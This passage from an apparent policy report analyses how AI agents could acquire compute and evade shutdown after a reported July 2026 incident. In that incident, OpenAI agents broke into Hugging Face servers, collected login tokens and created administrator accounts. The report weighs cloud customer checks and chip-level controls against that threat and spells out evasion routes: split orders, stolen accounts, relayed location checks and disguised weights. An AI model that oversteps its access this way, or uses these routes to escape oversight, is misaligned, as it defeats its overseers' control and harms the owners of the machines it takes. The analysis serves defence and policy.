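METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from the published account. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They still believe they had over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board, and a transfer of model weights would have been hard to miss.

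The table lists the steps of the threat model alongside what the agents did. Its last column uses Mistral Large 4 as the example of an open-weight model.

| Step | July 2026 | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | No sign of it | An ordinary download |
| Obtain money or credentials | Collected exposed login tokens | No easier |
| Obtain compute | Entered Hugging Face's servers and a Modal customer's container | Needs a machine with enough memory, such as one with eight H200s |
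| Run a copy there | No sign of it | Needs over 500 GB of weights on the machine |
| Keep access | Created administrator accounts in OpenAI's research systems | No easier |
| Avoid shutdown | Lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July; OpenAI later stopped the model | The developer cannot stop it |

### Why open weights would make containment harder

After the attack, OpenAI shut down every job that used the model's family, stopped all related training and locked the weights in restricted storage. The developer of an open-weight model could do none of this to copies that other people or agents were running. Each owner of a hijacked machine would have to find and remove the model separately, unless someone could switch off the chips remotely (see "Controls built into the chip").

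An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to steal its own weights, whereas developers of closed models guard theirs closely. METR thinks OpenAI's usual cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the July attack, but a model running on a hijacked machine would not have those filters.

If open-weight models trail closed models by four months to a year, one that matched the July agents would appear between November 2026 and July 2027. It could take longer, since the main model in the attack was an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The hardware would not be a great obstacle. At 70 agents per server, 700 agents would need ten servers with eight H200s each, which rent for about $5,000 to $12,000 a day in total.

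### Why hijacked fleets might stay small

Most computers an agent could break into would be of little use for running a large model. A typical company server has no accelerators, and neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the agents found any at Hugging Face. A server without accelerators might run Large 4 from ordinary memory, but at about five tokens per second it would take more than two days to write a million tokens. If an attack required that much reasoning, defenders could act faster than the agent.

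A copy on a suitable machine would be hard to hide from an attentive owner. The 4-bit weights would take about 80 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The accelerators would then be busy around the clock with a job that no employee had started. The owner could delete the model or disconnect the machine, and the agents would have to find another machine.

A fleet would grow only if it captured servers faster than owners recovered them. If the agents on each server take over *r* more suitable servers a day, and owners recover each server after *L* days on average, then *r* × *L* must be greater than 1. Hugging Face cut off its intruders about two days after they first ran programs on its servers. At that speed, the agents on each server would have to capture another at least every two days to keep the fleet from shrinking. If owners took a year, one capture a year would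 be enough. Growth would slow as easy targets ran out, and Lava's survey found only about 12,000 GPUs visible from the internet.

The speed of detection is therefore crucial, and the evidence from the July attack is mixed. Hugging Face noticed within days. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of the research organisations that UNC6508 entered took more than a year to notice. A fleet of hijacked machines would probably be short-lived at a well-run company but could last much longer in a laboratory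 where nobody checks how the accelerators are used.

Agents that rented their machines would avoid this problem. An owner has no reason to evict a paying customer, and each agent could cover its rent by making $7 to $17 a day through fraud or ordinary paid work. The agents would still need an account with a cloud company, but the models in AISI's tests were already better at obtaining money and compute than at the later steps. If the agents pay their rent, the cloud company may be the only one able to notice that no person is behind the account.

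## Customer checks and monitoring by cloud providers

Cloud companies cannot easily distinguish a paying AI agent, or a criminal who rents a server to run an unrestricted model, from any other customer. Banks have a similar problem with money launderers, and US law requires banks to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a company and report suspicious activity. Some researchers and governments want cloud companies to do the same for large users of AI accelerators. But the most detailed proposals concern developers who train very large models, and someone who only runs a downloaded model uses far too little compute to be covered.

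### Whom a provider would check

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require compute providers, mainly the large clouds, to run KYC checks on customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. They define that amount in total FLOP and suggest starting at the level of models such as GPT-4, with regular reviews as training becomes more efficient. They give no figure in chip-hours, but providers bill by the chip-hour and can easily convert. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 or H200 can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> per hour at 40% of its peak rate. Training GPT-4 would therefore take roughly 14 million chip-hours, which would cost about $35 million at io.net's rate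 for an H100.

Customers who order that much usually negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider can check them before the work begins. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, or 7 and 11 million chip-hours in this example. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

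The provider would record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors. It would also identify key staff and every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it, and record each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check the answers against official registries. The customer would explain in general terms what the compute was for, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit the explanation, such as a pattern typical of training from a customer that had said it was only deploying a model.

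The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs include being on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. A report would not automatically lead to refusal, but the provider would have to refuse above-threshold compute to any company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, unless the company had a licence. The government could also order the provider to pause or end service to anyone who broke the scheme's rules.

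Egan and Heim consider the possibility that a customer is an AI model seeking compute to copy itself, as a computer worm does. They want providers to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This might stop an agent with an invented identity, though passing KYC checks is one of the skills on which AISI tests models. The threshold is a bigger problem, because ten servers with eight H200s each, enough for 700 agents, would have to run for about 20 years before the scheme required any check.

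### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues build on this proposal by asking providers to secure their compute, keep records, verify customers and cut some of them off. The records would help investigators after an incident, and verification would cover both customers' identities and what they say about their work. The paper compares these duties to those of airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records of them and sometimes refuse to let them board.

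Cloud providers already keep detailed records for billing, and they can close an account whenever they need to. Their security is good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but probably not state-backed hackers. A provider can establish who a customer is if it tries hard enough, but at present it cannot tell which model the customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A government could therefore order providers to cut off a named person, but they would find it nearly impossible to enforce a ban on running unrestricted copies of Mistral Large 4.

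### What a provider can see

A provider's billing records show which chips a customer rents, how many, and for how many hours, and the customer has practically no way to falsify them. The equipment that keeps a data centre running also measures the power each machine draws and the traffic between machines. Some providers record how heavily each chip's processing cores and memory are used. A customer can disguise the patterns in these measurements, but probably only by slowing the job down. A customer's name, address and location are easier to fake than any of this data.

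Large-scale training keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns and exchange little with the internet. In large-scale inference, a model that serves the public receives outside requests all day, and its load rises and falls with demand. After interviewing six commercial providers, Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could probably tell the two apart, but they cite no direct test of this.

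The nearest evidence comes from a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on accelerators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Software trained on this data could tell ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. A commercial cloud would instead have to tell training from inference, which is probably harder. Researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves on a few types of machine, whereas a cloud's customers use many kinds of software and may want to hide what they are doing. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to tell from inference, because the model has to produce large amounts of output during training, which is itself inference.

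Even a perfect method would not help much against misuse. A criminal with 70 hacking agents and a software company with 70 coding agents are both running inference on the same kind of server, with similar power use. The provider might notice attacks that came directly from the rented machine, but the criminal could relay them through other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Confidential computing further limits what a provider can see. Some recent processors, including the H100, can run a job inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The provider can still see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power they use, but it can no longer examine the job itself, which providers normally do only to fix a fault or obey a legal order. An investigator with a warrant could get the customer's name and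 bills from the provider, but not the model or the prompts.

The same technology could also help regulators, because a customer could use it to prove which model was running without revealing anything else (a form of attestation, explained in "Controls built into the chip"). Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. A misuser would have no reason to offer such proof unless providers refused to serve customers without it.

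### A thousand years to reach the threshold

Suppose someone rents one server with eight H200s and keeps it running for a year at 40% of its peak rate:

8 chips × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

At that rate the server would take about a thousand years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs. The table shows the same comparison for other thresholds. Its last column is for 72 servers, the number an attacker would need to run one agent against each of 5,000 networks at once.

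| Threshold | Chip-hours | Time for one server | Time for 72 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, EU presumption of systemic risk | 7 million | 100 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly GPT-4 | 14 million | 200 years | 2.8 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, US order of 2023 | 70 million | 1,000 years | 14 years |

These times assume that the provider estimates computation by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and an assumed rate of work. Heim and colleagues also describe a more precise method, in which the provider measures the operations the chips actually perform. That would make the gap larger, because the chips do relatively little arithmetic during inference. The 70 agents in the earlier example produce about 115 million tokens a day at 104 billion operations per token, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a year. They would take more than 20,000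 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, not counting the arithmetic needed to read their input.

Rules that count the compute used for training therefore miss almost all misuse by inference, including attacks large enough to need dozens of servers. Egan and Heim did not design their scheme to catch such misuse. They leave out inference and acknowledge that malicious people can do harm with smaller models that the scheme would never cover. They expect nearly all customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. This makes the scheme easy to run, since a provider has to examine only a handful of companies, but anyone misusing an open-weight model would be among the many customers whom nobody examines.

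A threshold based on the number of chips a customer uses at one time would suit inference better than one based on a running total. The attacker with 72 servers needs 576 chips at once, even if the attack lasts only a day. If a provider checked every customer using 500 or more chips, that order would trigger a check on the first morning. Such customers pay about $30,000 a day or more, so there are relatively few of them and they can afford the paperwork. But the threshold would not affect fraud run on three servers, or a customer who uses a single server for an afternoon.

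### What a lower trigger would cost

A rule that covered those cases would have to apply to anyone who rents a single eight-chip server. Many of these customers are university groups, small companies and individual programmers. Egan and Heim oppose such a low threshold because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

Suppose 100,000 customers rent such a server during a year and 100 of them misuse it. Suppose an automatic alarm catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The alarm would flag 95 misusers and 4,995 honest customers, so only about one alarm in 54 would be correct. If each alarm took ten hours to investigate, about 28 full-time staff could handle them all, which is affordable for an industry of this size. The greater burden would fall on the 4,995 honest customers, who would have to explain their work or wait for access.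 The assumed accuracy is also optimistic, since providers have no demonstrated way to recognise harmful inference from power use and network traffic.

A simple identity check would raise no such alarms. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could combine light checks on all cloud customers with the full procedure for the largest ones. A light check would seldom stop a determined criminal, but it would give investigators a name to start from after an attack. It would probably deter people who would misuse a model only if they could do so anonymously.

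Even light checks raise privacy problems. Heim and colleagues defend their proposal partly by arguing that it affects a few large companies, while data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protects individuals. A rule for single servers would affect many individuals. Providers would have to store identity documents, which thieves could steal, for people who had done nothing suspicious. A journalist or dissident who rents a server to keep work from a government might reasonably fear that the government could demand the records.

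Banking gives some idea of what checks and monitoring would cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Cloud providers would spend far less because they have fewer customers and handle fewer transactions, but small providers would need many of the same procedures as large ones and have less revenue to pay for them.

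### US rules on cloud customers

The US government has tried several times to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders, to combat malicious hacking. President Biden's 2023 AI order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, but not American ones, regardless of how much compute the customer used.

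Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and the department does not appear to have issued one since. The revocation removed the basis for requiring reports on training runs, though the 2021 order could still support identity checks.

Congress and the Commerce Department have since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. In one case, Shanghai-based INF Tech got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia accelerators by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding INF Tech as a customer.

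The Remote Access Security Act would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, regulate such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

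Without waiting for the bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November and applies while the public can still comment. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

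Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work across a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns, so an operator abroad needs a licence before it begins to rent more than this amount to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

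The rule makes chip exporters responsible for checking their customers' customers. An exporter has to keep records of how a foreign data centre verifies its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't answer, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers access through an intermediary.

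This trigger measures capacity at one time, not accumulated training, and BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. INF Tech's order was roughly seven times the limit. But the trigger is too high to cover most of the misuse in question. The 72 servers in the earlier example have a combined TPP of about 9.1 million, or 76% of the limit, and a single server has about 1%. The rule also does not cover a fraud ring based in, say, France or Canada.

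The legal basis for the new rule on remote access is uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. BIS now claims that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited such rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules. If a court rejected BIS's claim, the new rule might not survive without the Act.

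### The EU, the UK and China

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to require cloud providers to verify who rents an accelerator. The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop, supply or use AI, so its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP applies to a model's developer, not the company that rented out the chips. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. A separate energy rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, or about 49 eight-chip servers, to report their energy use and data traffic, according to Heim and colleagues. These reports cover whole data centres and give no information about individual customers.

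UK regulations from 2018 likewise concern the security of cloud services. A bill introduced in November 2025 would extend them to large data centres, but it too covers protecting services and reporting incidents, not customers' identities.

China has gone further on identity checks. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies to collect users' real names for many online services, and the big Chinese cloud providers ask for real-name registration before they rent out a server in mainland China. The requirement has no compute threshold, so it can apply to the single server that American proposals would miss. Registration helps the authorities trace a renter, but the cloud company can't use it to see what the server is doing.

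### Ways around the checks

A stolen cloud account comes with the victim's verified identity, but supporters of KYC can reply that a good scheme keeps monitoring customers after the first check. A provider that knew a design firm had never used accelerators could ask for confirmation if the firm's account suddenly ordered eight H200s. Such a check works less well for a laboratory that orders these machines every week, and it requires someone at the victim's company to answer the provider.

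Customers can also divide their work among cloud providers. Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making several smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect dividing the work to be difficult for training, because developers need large numbers of chips with very fast connections between them. Inference doesn't need those connections, so agents on 72 servers at 72 different clouds would work about as well as agents on 72 servers in one building, and no provider would see an order for more than eight chips.

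Egan and Heim want providers to share information so that they can spot customers who buy from several of them. US competition law may restrict this, although the authorities have accepted similar sharing of information about cyber threats. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Congress made it a crime for bank customers to split up transactions to avoid reporting requirements, and it could do the same for cloud customers who split up orders. All of these measures require every provider to record who its customers are, even for small orders, and an attacker with several convincing false identities could still evade them.

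Some customers will look for providers that ask fewer questions. Egan and Heim expected the burden of customer checks to fall on a few rich companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which can afford a compliance department. But a misuser who needs one server can go to any of the dozens of smaller GPU clouds, to a marketplace that rents out other people's machines, or to a reseller. Providers may also ignore their duties if nobody enforces them. US banks largely ignored their reporting requirements for over a decade, and reports rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

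Checks on intermediaries can also be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and the US government is investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month.

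Chip sellers can press small clouds to check their customers even where no law requires it. Nvidia has said it will refuse to sell to companies that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report relayed by ABP Live. A seller could similarly insist on identity checks, and governments can attach conditions about customers to export licences. The threat of being refused chips would have little effect on a cloud that already has all the chips it wants or buys them second-hand.

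Customers can also turn to clouds abroad. A US rule can reach foreign clouds through their need for American chips, as the November rule does, but Egan and Heim warn that if the US acts alone, it could drive customers to countries with weaker rules. They recommend an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. To oversee frontier training, that body would have to monitor the data centres large enough for it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A server with eight accelerators uses about a thousandth of that power and could be housed in almost any country.

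### Objections from industry

Many cloud companies promise customers that nobody will look at their work, and customers with valuable secrets choose a provider partly for that reason. In 2023 an advisory committee to the US president on telecommunications security criticised plans for US cloud providers to verify all their foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee objected that the checks would do little against hackers, would invade privacy and would make American providers less competitive. A foreign hospital or ministry may hesitate to use an American provider that has to collect identity documents and could pass them to the US government.

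The objection about hackers is strong where the checks are light, because criminals can use stolen accounts, shell companies or false documents. It is weaker for large orders, where a provider has time to investigate and the customer has more to explain. The commercial objection would be weaker if other countries adopted the same checks, because American providers would then lose little business. But a country that didn't adopt the checks could attract customers who wanted to avoid them.

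Egan and Heim respond to the privacy objection by arguing that a provider can add up chip-hours without reading anyone's data, and that only a few very large customers would face close scrutiny. This is a good defence of a scheme for frontier training, but it cannot justify identity checks on everyone who rents a single server.

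## Controls built into the chip

A cloud company can check a customer's name but usually cannot tell which model the customer runs, and a fraud ring that owns its server does not use a cloud company. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the accelerator. The four main designs would make a chip prove its location, stop working without fresh permission, enforce rules that several parties have agreed on, or load only approved models. Most of this work is meant to counter smuggling. Hijacking is a different problem because a hijacked chip is where it should be and its lawful owner has permission to run it.

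Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. A "currently deployable" mechanism already has a working version, and a "near-term" one needs only ordinary engineering. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear plan for building it.

### How a chip proves what it is

All four designs depend on attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically what it is and what software it is running. Nvidia burns secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, carries Nvidia's signature. If someone asks for proof, the chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result. The person asking then compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

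Attestation services are already available. Nvidia's free monitoring service for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, runs daily attestation checks, but only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This excludes the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. A separate Intel service can attest H100s, one at a time or several at once.

A successful check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't identify the model. Ansari judges that proving the workload itself to a standard good enough for regulators requires R&D. Similar technology has a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected environment for ordinary processors.

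### Location verification

To find out where a chip is, a verifier sets up landmark servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

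distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. Suppose a server in Singapore tests a chip that should be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds. The chip is then within 600 km if the signal travelled by fibre, or within 900 km even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre and at least 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

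A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. It can also draw a circle around each of several landmarks and find where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tried this on a cloud GPU, accepting the true location and ruling out 9 of 11 false ones.

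Someone who has moved a chip to Shenzhen could leave a computer in Johor to forward the messages. The signature would be genuine, so only the extra travel time would expose the trick. The verifier has to accept some slow replies from honest chips, however, and this tolerance gives the attacker room. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the distance that an attacker can hide as:

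hidden distance = signal speed × (longest accepted time − fastest honest time) ÷ 2

A verifier that allows 26 milliseconds more than the fastest honest reply therefore cannot rule out Shenzhen. Much of the variation comes from the server's software and the internet. Rajaraman and colleagues want to avoid both by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip and testing it from a nearby base station. In their simulation, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide about 260 km of distance, and the verifier rejected every reply that an attacker had relayed over 300 km. They simulated one device on an otherwise idle cell, but in a real data centre hundreds or thousands of chips would share the cell.

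Satellite navigation is a less reliable alternative because an attacker can fake GPS signals, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out.

The basic timing method works on existing chips. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and Ansari rates the software version as near-term. Ansari also cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A version that could resist tampering by an owner with laboratory equipment requires R&D. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could install it in another machine in Johor, and that machine could then send the expected responses on time after the chip had left the country.

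In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the timing test as highly effective but note that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip without power cannot reply, so the verifier needs another way to find out whether a silent chip is in transit, in storage or in the wrong country. They suggest running the test continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

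None of this helps when someone misuses a chip without moving it. The intruders Google suspects are UNC6508 ran their models in their victims' cloud environments, so a landmark server would have placed those machines at their expected location.

### Licences that expire

A location check only produces a report, so Rajaraman and colleagues propose having the chip act on the result automatically. After each successful check, the verifier sends a signed lease, and the chip stops computing if the lease runs out before it passes another check. An earlier design, PowerCATS, destroyed the chip's key after a single failure. That would eventually disable honest chips, because the time limit rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. A chip checked every minute would fail by accident once or twice a day. With leases, such a failure causes at most a short pause, and the verifier investigates only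 after nine failures in the last thousand checks.

The same mechanism can enforce conditions other than location. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each accelerator. Each block performs some simple but necessary task, such as directing data left or right, and does so only while it has permission:

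1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the block does no work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
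5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The nonce keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, and calculates that after five years a new nonce would have about a 10<sup>−25</sup> chance of matching an old one. On those assumptions, the authoriser would have to sign two billion licences a day.

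A chip that needs regular permission stops even if its owner disconnects it from the internet, whereas a remote "off" signal would not reach a disconnected chip. The large number of blocks makes physical attacks harder, because someone with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can edit circuits, would have to alter thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging nearby circuits. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would have room for good protection against attacks that manipulate voltage or read secrets from a circuit's power use.

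Petrie's blocks require new silicon, and Ansari rates off-switches as requiring R&D. Petrie has also proposed a firmware version that would use the security hardware in existing chips. It could arrive sooner, but an attacker would only have to defeat one mechanism instead of thousands. An attacker might also reinstall older firmware that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the H100's protection against this as probably too weak. Ansari describes a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND that would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

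An off-switch that works by letting a licence expire adds almost nothing on a single hijacked server. The owner would keep renewing the licence to use the chips for legitimate work, which would also keep them running for the intruder. If the owner discovers the intruder, removing the model or unplugging the machine is faster than waiting for the licence to expire.

Expiring licences could add more if agents had taken over hundreds of servers whose owners did not respond. If each licence lasted a day, an authoriser that knew which chips were affected could stop them all within a day by withholding new licences. The authoriser would need a register linking chips to servers, and withholding licences would also stop the owners' work. Expiring licences would be most useful against a group that owns its chips, since no landlord or cloud company can cut that group off. Someone would still have to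 give the authoriser evidence of what the group was doing before it could act.

### Rules inside a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would enforce more detailed rules. The design puts a guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, which checks them against rules the parties have agreed on. It then lets the operation continue, blocks it, or produces a signed record for an inspector. If someone opens the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and may blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

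The rules could, for example, limit the amount of computation in a training run or require a record of the training data. They could also restrict where a chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area, so the owner would not have to reveal even the data centre's approximate location. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, strong FlexHEGs might make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the rules to hold wherever the chip was.

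FlexHEG needs new silicon and a new enclosure, and Ansari rates it as requiring R&D. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Engineers can focus on protecting one enclosure instead of thousands of blocks, but an attacker who gets past that enclosure defeats the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

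A limit on training compute would not stop an intruder from running a downloaded model on a hijacked server, because that involves no training. Restricting the chip to programs signed by its owner would be more useful, since it would stop an intruder who did not have the signing key. An intruder with administrator rights, like the one who took over a company's Amazon account in eight minutes, might be able to sign programs too, unless the owner kept the key where administrators could not access it.

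### Chips that load only approved models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes the design aimed most directly at open-weight misuse. Under this proposal, a GPU should not load a model without a certificate showing that the model meets a safety standard. The post compares these certificates to those that websites obtain from recognised authorities to show visitors that their connection is encrypted.

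The system could compute a hash of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and check whether that hash is on a signed list. The author suggests putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs generally need recent versions of CUDA, so owners of the latest hardware could not easily avoid the check by keeping old software. One commenter would prefer to build the check into the hardware, as Apple does to keep unapproved software off its phones.

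Encryption is easy to test, but the author concedes that nobody yet knows how to determine reliably whether a model is safe. The fallback is to approve the developer's original files and reject every altered version. This would block a copy of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed, but also a hospital's version fine-tuned on its own medical notes and a student's experiment. Because fine-tuning changes the weights at every step, a strict rule would also stop people from making new versions. To limit these effects, the author would apply the rule only to dangerously powerful models. Somebody would then have to decide which models those were, and the chip would have to recognise them even after users had changed them.

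Compression causes a similar problem. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral Large 4 are different files with different hashes, and volunteers often make their own compressed versions of popular models. Each version would need separate approval.

A determined misuser could also get around the list. A GPU processes arrays of numbers, and nothing in the numbers marks them as a language model. Someone could load the weights as data for a weather simulation, then run a program that treats them as a model. To prevent this, the chip would also have to reject every program that was not on an approved list, which would affect far more people than just AI developers. A list of approved weights also would not stop methods that change the model's internal signals while it runs, without altering the file. In some cases, the approved original is dangerous enough without modification. In OpenAI's cybersecurity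 tests, the unaltered gpt-oss did not refuse the tasks.

The author has built a proof of concept using a protected environment on AMD processors, because CUDA's source code is closed. No shipping accelerator has such a check, and Ansari's taxonomy has no entry for one. The nearest entry is workload attestation, which requires R&D. A CUDA version would need only new software, but an intruder with full control of a server could try to replace that software. Resisting this would require at least new firmware. The author considers Nvidia's incentives a bigger obstacle than the engineering, since the check would limit what customers could do with the company's products.

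| Design | What it needs | Ansari's rating | Effect on a hijacked server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software on current chips; new silicon for strong protection | Near-term; strong version requires R&D | None, if the server has not moved |
| Licensed operation | New firmware for a weak version; new silicon for security blocks | Requires R&D | Stops it once someone has reported it and the licence has expired |
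| FlexHEG | New silicon and a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D | Depends on the rule; a limit on training would have none |
| Approved models | New software for a weak version; new firmware or silicon for a strong one | Not rated | Blocks an altered model unless the intruder disguises it |

### Kill switches and who holds the keys

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that hospitals use GPUs in scanners and air-traffic systems use them to track planes, and warned that a built-in off-switch would help hackers. It cited the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

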